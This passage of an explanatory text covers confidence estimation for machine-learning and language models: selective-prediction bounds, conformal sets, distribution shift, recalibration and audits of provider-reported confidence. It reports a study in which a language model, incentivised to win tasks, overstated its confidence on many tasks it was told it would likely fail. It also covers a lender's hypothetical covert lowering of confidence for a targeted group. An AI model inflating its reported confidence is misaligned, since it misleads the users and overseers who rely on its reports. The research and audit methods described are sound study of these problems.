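Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on image classifiers, using the highest softmax probability as the score and δ = 0.001. They chose cut-offs on about 5,000 labelled images for the two CIFAR datasets and 25,000 for ImageNet, then measured the results on the same number of new images.

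| Images and network | Error limit | Coverage | Error rate among used predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 2% | 21.3% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 10% | 59.5% | 9.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2% | 25.9% | 1.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 10% | 65.0% | 9.9% |

The error rate on new images stayed below the bound in all 38 reported combinations of network, task and limit. The coverage lost in meeting a limit depends on the model's accuracy and on the score. On ImageNet at 60 per cent coverage, the error rate was 10 per cent when the score was the highest softmax probability and more than 20 per cent when it came from dropout sampling.

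The proof has a weak point, though. It treats each cut-off as if someone had fixed it in advance, whereas the search chooses the next cut-off after seeing how many errors the last one let through. Dividing δ by the number of cut-offs tried does not fully account for that choice. The good results on new images suggest that the effect is small, but an auditor who has to defend the guarantee can avoid the problem entirely. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which accepts or rejects a model's answers with the help of a formal proof checker, describes two ways to do so:

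- Fix a list of possible cut-offs beforehand and divide δ by the length of the list. The estimator may then pick any cut-off on the list whose bound is low enough.
- Choose one cut-off on part of the labelled sample and compute its bound on the rest, with the full δ.

For the answers at 0.95 in the invented sample, splitting the labels in half gives a bound of about 13 per cent, the same as testing three cut-offs on all the labels. Testing 100 cut-offs on all the labels would raise the bound to about 15 per cent, so splitting is better when there are many cut-offs to test.

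*When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) still uses the binary search, applying it to models that identify molecules from mass spectra. The search always returns a cut-off, but if the score is poor, the bound that comes with it can be far above the limit the user asked for. The method in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) sets a limit on the error rate and a minimum for coverage, and returns "infeasible" if it cannot certify both.

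### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of a single answer with a confidence score. The sets are larger when the prediction is less certain, and the method guarantees how often they contain the right answer. A doctor might get "melanoma" for a clear photograph and "melanoma or harmless mole" for an unclear one.

The user chooses an error rate α. The common version, which statisticians call split or inductive conformal prediction, then works as follows:

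1. For each of n labelled cases, compute a nonconformity score, which is higher the worse the right answer fits the model's output. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer.
2. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and let k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.
3. Let q be the k-th lowest score. If k is greater than n, q is infinite.
4. For a new case, compute the score of every possible answer and put those with a score of at most q in the set.

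Unlike the methods above, this requires the correct answer for each example in the labelled sample, not just whether the prediction was right or wrong.

Suppose nine labelled photographs of skin lesions have scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.90, and the user accepts an error rate of 20 per cent. Then k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8 and q = 0.60, so each set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.40.

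| Melanoma | Harmless mole | Other | Set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Melanoma |
| 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.10 | Melanoma, harmless mole |
| 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.30 | Empty |

An empty set may mean that the photograph is unlike anything in the sample. If the user asked for an error rate of 5 per cent, k would be 10. Only nine cases are available, so q would be infinite and every set would contain all three diagnoses. A 5 per cent error rate requires at least 19 labelled cases.

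The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the n labelled cases and the new one would be equally probable in any order. Independent draws from one population satisfy this. If no two scores are equal, the score of the new case's right answer is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. The chance that it is among the k lowest is therefore k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and is 8/10 in the example. The set contains the right answer whenever that happens, and ties can only raise the chance. The argument holds however the model works and whether or not its probabilities are calibrated.

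Exchangeability fails if the sample contains ten photographs of each patient and the next photograph shows a new patient, or if the cases change over time.

The promised 1 − α is an average over new cases and over all the labelled samples the estimator might have drawn, so coverage with a particular sample can be lower. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) uses the same binomial calculation as before to show how much lower it is likely to be. For a nominal set coverage of 90 per cent, the estimator can be 95 per cent sure that the true set coverage is at least 85 per cent with 100 labels, and at least 88 per cent with 1,000.

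### Conformal sets from text alone

Conformal prediction is hard to apply to a language model that returns only text, because the model gives no probabilities for computing the score and there are too many possible answers to list. *Conformal Language Modeling* (2023) avoids listing them by sampling answers until the set very probably contains an acceptable one, but it still needs the probability of each sampled answer. Su, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *API Is Enough*, instead use how often each answer comes up. They calculate that estimating a probability to within 1 percentage point would take 9,604 samples, but conformal prediction needs only a reasonable ranking of the answers, for which about 30 samples may be enough.

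Suppose 30 samples give Canberra 21 times, Sydney 6 times and Melbourne 3 times. If the score is 1 minus the frequency, the three answers score 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9. With q = 0.8, the set contains Canberra and Sydney. Many answers have the same frequency and so tie, which is why Su and colleagues add two terms to the score. One raises the scores of all the answers to a question when they vary more, and the other lowers the score of an answer that resembles the most frequent one.

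They tested the method with Llama-2-13B on TriviaQA.

| Chosen error rate | Set coverage | Average set size | Average set size using output probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 80.1% | 2.19 | 2.25 |
| 30% | 70.3% | 1.08 | 1.21 |
| 45% | 55.2% | 0.66 | 0.74 |

The last column is for ordinary split conformal prediction. As with semantic entropy, doing without the probabilities seems to do little harm. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) reports a similar result for multiple-choice questions.

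The chosen error rates are high because the samples for a question sometimes never include the right answer. When this happens for a labelled question, that question gets an infinite score. With 1,000 labelled questions and a target of 90 per cent, k is 901, so 100 such questions are enough to make q infinite, and no list of sampled answers can then carry the guarantee. More samples help only if the model sometimes gives the right answer. The smallest error rate in the published results was 20 per cent on TriviaQA and 35 per cent on a harder collection of search questions, where the average answer set held more than five answers.

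### Releasing a wrong answer and errors among released answers

Most systems have to act on one answer, so they need a rule for turning prediction sets into decisions. Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, use the prediction if the set contains exactly one label and raise an alarm if it contains several. Their best-known score uses the network's internal activations and is based on the labels of similar training images. On German traffic signs, it gave 1.1 per cent errors and 3.5 per cent alarms at α = 0.01, and 2.0 per cent errors and 0.2 per cent alarms at α = 0.02. A score based only on output probabilities gave 0.9 per cent errors and 7.1 per cent alarms at α = 0.01.

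If a system releases an answer only when it is alone in its set, a released wrong answer means that the right one was missing from the set. The chance of this is at most α. But α limits the share of all cases in which the system releases a wrong answer, and a user usually cares about the share of released answers that are wrong. The two are related by

error rate among released answers = (chance of releasing a wrong answer) / coverage.

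In the invented sample, if a system releases the 600 answers at 0.95, 10 per cent of the released answers are wrong, and these errors make up 6 per cent of all cases. The gap between the two rates becomes large when coverage is low.

Boursinos and Koutsoukos overlook this when they describe a set with one label as a prediction with an error rate of α. In their second task, steering a robot along a wall, one of the scores with α = 0.01 gave an overall error rate of 0.9 per cent, within the guaranteed 1 per cent, but 93.9 per cent of the sets contained several labels. The robot could therefore act on at most 6.1 per cent of cases. If all the errors fell among those cases, about 15 per cent of the predictions it could act on were wrong.

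*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in discussing conformal methods for withholding answers. The paper's own experiment, which carried no guarantee, illustrates it by comparing two filters on Qwen3-14B's answers to TriviaQA questions. One used recalibrated P(True), and the other was a correctness predictor trained on the model's past answers.

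| Filter | Coverage | Error rate among released answers | Wrong answers released, as a share of all questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P(True), recalibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | 4.6% |
| Trained correctness predictor | 30.9% | 14.5% | 4.5% |

Both filters would meet a 5 per cent limit on the chance of releasing a wrong answer, with almost no difference between them on that measure. But someone who reads only the released answers would find far fewer mistakes with the trained predictor. The cut-off method of Geifman and El-Yaniv suits such a reader better because it directly limits the error rate among released answers. A limit on wrong releases as a share of all cases suits someone who bears the total damage from a fixed stream of cases. Where to set either limit depends on how much harm errors and delays cause, which a later section discusses.

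### Why a guarantee cannot hold for every input

These guarantees describe averages over cases like those in the labelled sample. They can fail when the inputs or the model change, although *Certify or Refuse* (2026) shows how to certify a cut-off under some changes in the inputs and refuse under others. Even without any change, an average can hide poor results for one group. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95 per cent of patients. The predictions could still be wrong for every patient under 25 if they are right often enough for older patients. A patient would prefer a 95 per cent guarantee for people with exactly their own age, history and symptoms.

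No method can usefully give that guarantee without assumptions about the data. Vovk proves that if a method guarantees coverage of 1 − α for every input, whatever the population, then for almost any input that does not recur exactly, the prediction set must include each possible label with probability at least 1 − α. The set must therefore contain, on average, at least (1 − α) times the number of labels, which is about 41 labels for 43 kinds of traffic sign at 95 per cent coverage.

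The idea behind the proof is fairly simple:

1. Take a particular photograph, and pick any label, say "stop".
2. Imagine a second world that differs from ours in one respect. For photographs almost identical to this one, the right label is always "stop".
3. Such photographs are so rare that a labelled sample would almost certainly contain none. The method therefore sees the same data in both worlds and returns the same set for the photograph.
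4. In the second world, the promise requires the set to contain "stop" at least 95 per cent of the time. It must therefore do so in ours as well, even if the photograph clearly shows a speed limit.
5. The same argument works for every other label.

It also rules out a useful upper bound on the error rate for a single input. The data can't exclude the possibility that the model is always wrong on inputs like this one, so the bound would nearly always have to be 100 per cent. Real data are rarely so erratic, and we can reasonably assume that similar inputs have similar error rates, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption. A useful bound is possible without it when exactly the same input recurs, such as a row in a table with a few yes-or-no columns, because we can collect labels for that input.

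A weaker guarantee does not help much if the groups it covers are not specified in advance. Barber and colleagues considered guaranteeing 95 per cent coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, however it is defined. A crude solution is to use sets with 99.5 per cent coverage overall. Even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would affect at most 0.5/10, or 5 per cent, of it. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better, and sets with 99.5 per cent coverage are often too large to be useful.

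Groups chosen in advance can each have their own guarantee. Vovk runs the conformal procedure separately within each group, which gives each its own q. The leaves of an uncertainty wrapper work in the same way, as does a separate cut-off for each type of question. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists further methods that make set coverage more even across inputs, such as giving more weight to similar labelled cases. Each separate guarantee needs its own labelled cases. Bounding the error rate at 1 per cent with 99.9 per cent confidence takes 688 error-free cases for one group and 6,880 for ten, so separate guarantees are usually practical only for the few groups in which an error would matter most.

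## What happens when the inputs or the model change

Every confidence estimate uses past answers to judge new ones. The guarantees in the previous section require old and new cases to be exchangeable, and the other methods also assume they are alike. But calibration, discrimination or both can get worse when customers start sending new kinds of document, hard cases become more common, or providers replace their models. The right remedy depends on which has got worse.

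### What each change damages

New kinds of input can damage both an estimator's ranking of answers and its probabilities. Suppose an estimator has learned that a model's long answers are often wrong. If the right answers to a new type of question are long, the estimator will rank them too low and its probabilities will be wrong.

A larger share of hard cases mainly damages calibration. In the invented sample of 1,000 answers, 77 per cent are right. Suppose that figure falls to 50 per cent, but the mix of scores within the right answers and within the wrong answers stays the same. AUROC stays at 0.73 because it only compares the scores of right answers with those of wrong ones, but an answer with any given score is now less likely to be right.

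| Score | Share right before | Share right after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 90% | 73% |
| 0.70 | 60% | 31% |
| 0.40 | 50% | 23% |

If the overall share of right answers goes from π to π′, the odds p/(1 − p) at every score change by the factor

r = [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)].

Here r is 0.30, so odds of 9 to 1 become 2.7 to 1. An estimator that separates hard cases from easy ones may avoid the problem. If it reports 0.95 for routine questions and 0.80 for rare ones, both figures stay correct even if the proportion of each changes.

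Replacing a model, or updating it without notice, usually worsens the calibration of confidence estimates because accuracy changes. The estimates are more likely to still rank answers well if they depend mostly on how hard the questions are, since models tend to fail on the same ones. Pinocchio, for example, still ranked the answers of unseen models fairly well, although its probabilities needed refitting. Stated confidence is probably more easily disrupted, because an update can change how a model expresses it.

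Even if neither the inputs nor the model has changed, confidence estimates can be badly calibrated for a subgroup, or can rank its wrong predictions above its correct ones. Average results can hide this, so the user may notice only when the subgroup becomes more common.

### Recalibration on unfamiliar inputs

In the classic test of calibration under distribution shift, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on images, newsgroup posts and records of online advertisements, then made the test cases less and less like the training data. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. They also tested the text classifier on posts from newsgroups it had never seen, and replaced entries in the advertising records with random ones.

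Calibration got worse for every method as the shift grew. With temperature scaling, ECE was low on undistorted and slightly distorted photographs but rose sharply with stronger distortion. On the altered advertising records, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than no recalibration. Ensembles of ten separately trained networks did best on most tasks, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help under medium or strong distortion, so model size alone does not explain the ensembles' advantage.

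These classifiers are small and old, but recalibration also transferred badly in a 2026 test of a language model. Terven and colleagues tested their two filters, which release an answer only if its estimated probability of being right is above a threshold. They fitted the filters to Qwen3-14B's answers on TriviaQA, then applied them without refitting to NQ-Open, another set of short factual questions.

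| Filter | Threshold | Error rate on TriviaQA | Error rate on NQ-Open | Coverage on NQ-Open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P(True), recalibrated | 0.65 | 23.0% | 63.2% | 21.2% |
| Trained correctness predictor | 0.65 | 16.2% | 45.7% | 14.7% |
| Trained correctness predictor | 0.85 | 11.3% | 33.8% | 4.3% |

At a threshold of 0.65, a calibrated filter should release at most 35 per cent wrong answers, and at 0.85 at most 15 per cent. Both filters managed this on TriviaQA and missed it by a wide margin on NQ-Open. (P(True) released only two TriviaQA answers and one NQ-Open answer at 0.85, too few to judge.)

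The ranking held up better, at least for the trained predictor. Its AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.787, while P(True)'s fell from 0.779 to 0.648. A user with some NQ-Open labels could therefore keep the predictor and raise the threshold, but few answers would then pass.

On NQ-Open, recalibrating P(True) with the function fitted on TriviaQA still improved its Brier score, from 0.544 to 0.237. But reporting 0.5 for every answer would have scored 0.25, so the recalibrated estimates were barely useful.

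The automatic grading in this test accepted only answers that matched a reference, so it marked some correct answers wrong. A partial review found 19 such answers among the NQ-Open responses. The true error rates are therefore lower than those measured, but the review covered too few responses to show by how much.

### When the best score changes

A third party who chooses a confidence score by testing on familiar inputs may pick the wrong one for unfamiliar inputs. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, trained small language models to list the people, organisations and places named in US financial filings. They tested the models on about 300 sentences from each of three sources: more filings, financial news, and tweets on general topics.

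The table gives the AUROC of three scores for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, averaged over three training runs. Agreement is the share of five repeated outputs that contain the same name.

| Score | Filings | News | Tweets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the whole output, adjusted for length | 0.839 | 0.661 | 0.626 |
| Probability of the name's own tokens | 0.801 | 0.690 | 0.721 |
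| Agreement among repeated outputs | 0.690 | 0.671 | 0.682 |

The whole-output probability was best on filings and worst on the other two sources. A plausible explanation from Zheng and colleagues is that most of the output is brackets, quotation marks and other formatting, which the model produces with near certainty whatever the text is about. On tweets, the average whole-output probability stayed above 0.9 even for wrong names.

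For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the best score also changed on unfamiliar text, but not to the same one. The probability of the name's tokens was best on filings (0.819), and agreement was best on news (0.744) and tweets (0.663). These results come from one training run, and the scores were close together on tweets. They therefore don't identify a score that is safe everywhere, but they are a good reason to compare scores again on new inputs.

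Agreement had the lowest ECE on all three sources, between 0.10 and 0.12 for the smaller model. But ECE averages over confidence groups, and this hid a drop in accuracy in the most confident group on news and tweets, where accuracy should have kept rising. The model kept picking out prominent capitalised words as names, so repeated outputs agreed on the same mistake. A user who accepts only the most confident predictions would be relying on this group, and a system that looks up documents only when confidence is low would not correct these errors.

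A score that still ranks predictions well may leave the user with few predictions to accept. On filings, 34.3 per cent of sentences contained an error, but the rate was below 2 per cent among the 40 per cent of sentences with the highest name probability. On news, the overall rate was 58.8 per cent, and it fell to between about 15 and 25 per cent when only a small share of sentences was accepted. On tweets, about 95 per cent of sentences contained an error, and no score separated out a large group of mostly correct ones, although the name probability had an AUROC of 0.721 for single names.

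The tweets are an extreme test, since the models had trained on only about 1,000 sentences of filings. Larger models may well do better. But whatever the model's size, a filter can only select right answers that the model has produced.

### Internal activations on new documents

Internal activations can add a lot of information on familiar data but lead to wrong confidence estimates on new data. In *VERDICT*, Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues (2026) built an outside estimator for Gemini 3 Flash, which extracted values such as dates and names from business documents. They had no access to Gemini's activations, so they ran a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to mark where on the page each value came from. A small network then used signals from the open model to estimate the probability that the value was right and the probability that the marked location was right.

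They trained this network on 75,469 fields from two collections of documents. The test used 15,291 fields from the same collections and two unfamiliar kinds of form (notices from large shareholders and registrations of foreign agents). The table gives the AUROC for the location after they fine-tuned the open model to find locations.

| Signals used | Familiar documents | Shareholder notices | Foreign-agent forms |
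| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output probabilities | 0.759 | 0.644 | 0.714 |
| Output probabilities and text check | 0.797 | 0.778 | 0.765 |
| Output probabilities and internal activations | 0.861 | 0.598 | 0.697 |
| All of these | 0.867 | 0.636 | 0.739 |

The text check reads the words inside the marked area, compares them with the extracted value, and counts how often that value appears in the document. It was less informative than the activations on familiar documents but much more informative on new ones, where adding the activations made it worse. This makes sense because, on any form, a mismatch between the value and the words at its supposed location suggests an error.

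The activations still contained the information on new forms, but in a different pattern. Harikrishnan and colleagues fitted a simple linear model to activations from one middle layer. Its AUROC on shareholder notices was 0.493, no better than guessing, when they fitted it on familiar documents, and 0.911 when they fitted it on other shareholder notices.

This reversal occurred for the location but not for the value. For the value, activations from the fine-tuned model still improved on output probabilities alone for both new forms, but they added little or nothing once the estimator included the text check. Calibration failed on the new forms even with all the signals, as the ECE for the value rose from 0.031 on familiar documents to 0.193 on shareholder notices and 0.354 on foreign-agent forms.

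Before fine-tuning, the open model found the right place for only 1.9 per cent of the fields in shareholder notices. The confidence estimates for these locations still scored almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.980 and an ECE of 0.006. The estimator correctly gave nearly all the locations a low confidence, so a user who required at least 0.5 could accept only 1 per cent of them. A good ECE on new data is of little use unless the user also checks how many answers pass the threshold.

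### A new agent

A correctness predictor may be well calibrated for most new models and badly calibrated for a few. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) examines a predictor that reads the steps a coding agent has taken so far and estimates the probabilities that the run will succeed or fail. If either probability reaches 0.95, the system stops the run early.

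The data consisted of 4,989 runs by ten models on 500 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each model, the audit trained the predictor on the other nine and then applied it to that model. Across all ten, average confidence was 0.02 higher than the success rate when the predictor predicted success, and the gap was 0.11 when it predicted failure.

When the predictor expected success, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was small overall but large for GPT-5-mini. It stopped 235 of that model's runs because it expected success, with an average confidence of about 0.97, but only 78 per cent of them succeeded. For Claude Opus 4.6, its confidence was too high by 0.11 when it predicted failure, although this figure comes from only 41 runs.

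A weaker model succeeds less often, which could explain part of the problem. Cao corrected for this with the odds formula above, using each model's true success rate. The average gap for failure fell from 0.11 to 0.04, but GPT-5-mini's gap for success fell only from 0.19 to 0.14, and the gap for Claude Opus 4.6 hardly changed. A real user would not yet have the outcomes needed to calculate the true success rates, so these results show the most that this kind of adjustment could have achieved here.

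A further test applied the same predictor to two models at a time, both left out of its training, so differences in training could not explain differences between the models' results. The two models' corrected gaps typically differed by 0.02 for success and 0.04 for failure, below the 0.05 threshold the audit had set in advance as evidence of a widespread problem. GPT-5-mini's error for success and Claude Opus 4.6's for failure persisted regardless of which other model was also left out.

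The audit did not establish that these errors also occur on TerminalBench, which tests agents on command-line tasks. There, the predictor was never confident enough to predict that GPT-5-mini would succeed. For Claude Opus 4.6, the gap for failure was 0.06 over 45 decisions, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.26. The errors may therefore depend on the combination of model and task. The audit also covers only very confident decisions and doesn't report how well the predictor ranks all runs. Still, it shows that a threshold can be unsafe for a new model even when average results on past models are good.

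### Groups hidden in the average

Abstaining on uncertain cases can widen the gap in accuracy between groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), using five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. In each, models were known to rely on a misleading association. For example, patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube to drain it, so a model may learn to look for the tube. It then fails on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

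As the system abstained more, average accuracy rose on all five sets, but the group with the lowest accuracy often gained little or nothing:

- When the task was to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy in the worst group fell.
- On X-rays, photographs of birds and online comments, it sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell.
- When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, reducing coverage from 100 to 50 per cent raised the worst group's accuracy from 65 to 75 per cent. In the next-worst group, it rose from 77 to 95 per cent.

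The explanation is how confident the model is when it is wrong. Jones and colleagues define a prediction's margin as its confidence if it is right, and the negative of its confidence if it is wrong. A confidence of 0 means completely unsure. Abstaining below a confidence threshold removes the predictions with margins closest to 0. Suppose the margins in each of two groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the system abstains when confidence is below 1.

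| Average margin | Accuracy without abstaining | Accuracy with abstaining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 84% | 96% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% |

In the second group, the model is wrong more often than right, and its most confident predictions are the least accurate. Raising the threshold therefore lowers accuracy in that group, though overall accuracy can still improve if the group is small.

Harikrishnan and colleagues provide a more recent example of a hidden group. When a form has several fields of the same type, such as two dates, an extractor can put a real date in the wrong field. The AUROC for the value was 0.05 to 0.13 lower for such fields than for the others in all six combinations of model version and document type. An overall AUROC would not show this difference, but a user can identify the at-risk fields from the form alone and send them for review.

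Jones and colleagues found that abstaining helped every group when training had first made the model about equally accurate across groups. Only the provider can do that training, and it requires group labels. An outsider can compute accuracy, calibration and AUROC separately for each relevant group if the labelled sample records each case's group. If confidence scores within a group still tend to be higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones, a separate recalibration or threshold for that group may be enough. If that ranking is reversed, no increasing function can repair it, and the group needs a different estimator or its cases should go straight to the fallback.

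### Noticing a change

Users can't rely on confidence scores to detect when inputs have become unfamiliar. Ovadia and colleagues tested handwritten-digit classifiers on images that contained no digits, and most methods still produced high confidence scores. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend a separate check before the confidence filter to send very unfamiliar inputs directly to human review, but they did not build one.

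The estimator can check whether the inputs have changed without needing marked answers. It mixes, for example, 500 old inputs with 500 new ones and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier does no better than chance on inputs kept out of training, it has found no difference between old and new. If it does much better, someone should look at what changed, because a new type of contract may cause problems that a new letterhead might not. A similar classifier can flag individual inputs, but the user has to choose how unusual an input must be before the system rejects it.

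Checking inputs will not reveal a silent update to the model, because the inputs stay the same. To detect one, the user can resend a fixed set of questions with known answers at intervals. Comparing the answers question by question is more sensitive than comparing overall accuracies. Suppose 180 of 200 answers were right last month and 170 are right now. Treated as two separate samples, these figures are compatible with chance. But if 14 answers went from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 3 per cent of the time. Language models vary from one run to the next, so some answers will change in both directions even without an update.

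The fixed set also goes out of date as real cases change, so the user still needs to mark a fresh random sample on a schedule. Suppose an estimator puts the accuracy of accepted answers at 90 per cent, and the user marks 100 of them each month. If the estimate is right, the user should find about ten errors. A user who investigates whenever there are 17 or more would have a false alarm in about 2 per cent of months, and would detect a doubling of the error rate in about 81 per cent of the months after it happened. Smaller changes need larger samples or several months of results. A lender who waits a year for outcomes can't detect a change quickly this way and has to rely more on checking inputs.

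### Repairing the estimates

Before adjusting the confidence estimates, the estimator should label a random sample of predictions from the new use as right or wrong and compute AUROC. If right answers still rank above wrong ones, temperature or Platt scaling on the new labels can correct the probabilities. Someone who needs only a yes-or-no decision can set a new threshold instead. Neither adjustment can improve the ranking. In Harikrishnan and colleagues' tests, fitting one temperature on 100 new labels lowered ECE in all eight comparisons on unfamiliar forms, but ECE remained between 0.07 and 0.35.

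The odds formula also relies on the old ranking, because it works only if right and wrong answers each keep their old distribution of scores. The only new information it needs is the share of new answers that are right, but an estimate of that share from a small sample is uncertain. In the invented example, if 50 of 100 new answers are right, the corrected probability for a score of 0.95 is 0.73, but the true value could be between about 0.64 and 0.80.

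Reweighting old labels can help when the mix of cases has changed and the estimator can recognise each kind of case. Each kind's weight is its share in the new use divided by its share in the old sample. In the invented sample, answers with a confidence of 0.95 are right 95 per cent of the time on routine questions and 80 per cent on rare ones. If the proportion of these answers that concern rare questions rises from one in three to five in six, the share that are right becomes (1/6) × 0.95 + (5/6) × 0.80, or 0.825. This calculation needs no new labels, but it assumes that accuracy on each kind of question has not changed, and it can't help with kinds missing from the old sample. If the estimator uses the weights only to refit a recalibration function, the old ranking of answers must also still hold. Using them to retrain a correctness predictor can change the ranking.

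When the ranking fails, the estimator needs a different score or a refitted correctness predictor. Harikrishnan and colleagues trained a network on familiar documents, then continued training it on a few fields from each new form. The table gives AUROC on other documents of the same kind.

| Form | New labels | Location, before | Location, after | Value, before | Value, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
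| Shareholder notices | 117 | 0.641 | 0.905 | 0.605 | 0.799 |
| Foreign-agent forms | 124 | 0.675 | 0.829 | 0.841 | 0.745 |

Continuing to train the old network worked better than starting from scratch at every number of labels tested. The 117 fields came from only ten documents, so the labelling would be a small job for most customers.

Refitting made one of the four rankings worse, the one for extracted values on foreign-agent forms. About 86 per cent of those values were right, so 124 labels would contain only about 17 errors to learn from. Even with 358 labels, AUROC was only 0.769, lower than before refitting. The test set for this form was also small, so some of the drop may be chance. An estimator should therefore compare the old and refitted rankings on labels that were not used to fit either, and keep the old one if it is still better.

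## When the provider has an interest in the reported confidence

The checks and repairs so far assume that nobody is trying to distort the numbers. But confidence affects what people do with a prediction, so a provider may gain by reporting a confidence that is too high or too low. Deliberate distortion can be harder to find than ordinary miscalibration, because the provider can limit it to particular cases and prepare for the tests it expects.

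### Reasons to report too much or too little

A company that sells predictions usually wants its reported confidence to look high. If customers pay for each answer they use, the company earns nothing from answers that fall below a customer's confidence threshold. Sellers have the same reason to exaggerate average accuracy. Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate, but the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that independent testing had found an accuracy of 53 per cent on general-purpose text. Workado settled, and the FTC's final order bars it from making such claims without reliable evidence. A regulator can check an average much more easily than a separate figure for each answer.

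*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies this conflict as a repeated game in which an agent reports its confidence and a user either gives it the task or does the work herself. Exaggeration wins the agent more tasks but can damage its reputation. The researchers had a language model play the agent and told it its true chance of success, so any exaggeration had to come from the incentives. The model reported high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. The manipulation continued on real tasks, where the model had to estimate its own accuracy. This does not show that any provider trains its models to exaggerate, but training a model to keep users engaged might unintentionally have that effect.

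An institution that wants to turn certain people away has the opposite incentive. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a lender that wants to avoid a particular group. Openly rejecting these applicants could attract a regulator's attention, so the lender has its model report low confidence for them, then puts them through a convoluted review or imposes demanding requirements until they give up. The regulator sees few rejections, and the lender can present the extra scrutiny as caution.

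Rabanser and colleagues show that a provider can lower a model's confidence for chosen cases without reducing its accuracy, so an auditor who checks only accuracy will not notice. They tested this on two tabular and two image datasets.

| Task and targeted cases | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after | Calibration error in the affected confidence group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
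| Loan repayment: applicants under 35 with low credit scores who want a home improvement loan | 91.7% | 91.8% | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.11 |
| Income: married people in professional jobs | 85.0% | 84.9% | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.09 |
| Objects in photographs: willows | 84.0% | 83.9% | 0.066 | 0.182 | 0.58 |
| Age from a photograph: white men | 56.9% | 57.0% | 0.067 | 0.173 | 0.33 |

Accuracy also stayed high within the targeted groups. The model's predictions were correct for nearly 94 per cent of the targeted loan applicants, even though its reported confidence in those predictions was low.

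### Confidential Guardian

Artificially low confidence shows up in a reliability diagram. If a model gives a confidence of 0.6 for applicants on whom its predictions are correct 94 per cent of the time, predictions with a confidence near 0.6 will be correct more than 60 per cent of the time. An auditor with access to the model could easily plot the diagram, but a lender may refuse to hand over the model. If the lender sends only a list of confidence values, it can make them up.

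Rabanser and colleagues propose a defence called Confidential Guardian, which uses a zero-knowledge proof to avoid both problems. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement about secret information is true without revealing anything else about that information. If the statement is false, even a party that cheats has almost no chance of convincing the other.

The audit works as follows:

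1. The auditor supplies reference data with known outcomes, sets the number of confidence groups, and publishes a limit α on the calibration error.
2. The provider commits to a model. This cryptographic step keeps the model's weights secret but prevents the provider from swapping in another model during the audit.
3. The provider runs the model on every reference case and proves that the resulting probabilities came from the committed model.
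4. It assigns each case to a group according to its highest class probability. For each group, it keeps hidden totals of the cases, the confidence values and the right predictions.
5. It proves that |a_b − c_b| is below α for every group b, where a_b is the share of right predictions and c_b the mean confidence.
6. The auditor learns whether all the groups passed, and nothing else about the model.

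Testing each group separately is stricter than setting the same limit on ECE. The targeted loan applicants made up only 2 per cent of the cases, so ECE rose to 0.029, but the error in the affected group was 0.11. Smaller reductions in confidence were harder to detect. The mildest reduction tested on the loan data produced an error of 0.04 in the affected group. But it also made the targeted applicants' confidence overlap much more with everyone else's, which makes it less useful to a lender trying to single them out.

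For small models, the audit takes a reasonable amount of time and communication. Each loan case took 0.42 seconds and 2.8 megabytes, so auditing all 9,000 reference cases would take about an hour and 25 gigabytes. For the age model, Rabanser and colleagues estimate 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes per photograph. At that rate, its 4,741 reference photographs would take 18 days and 6 terabytes. They simulated both parties on one laptop, so better hardware would speed up the audit, and they suggest spreading the work over several machines or using fewer reference cases. Even so, auditing a large language model this way would be far from practical at present.

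### Weaknesses of the defence

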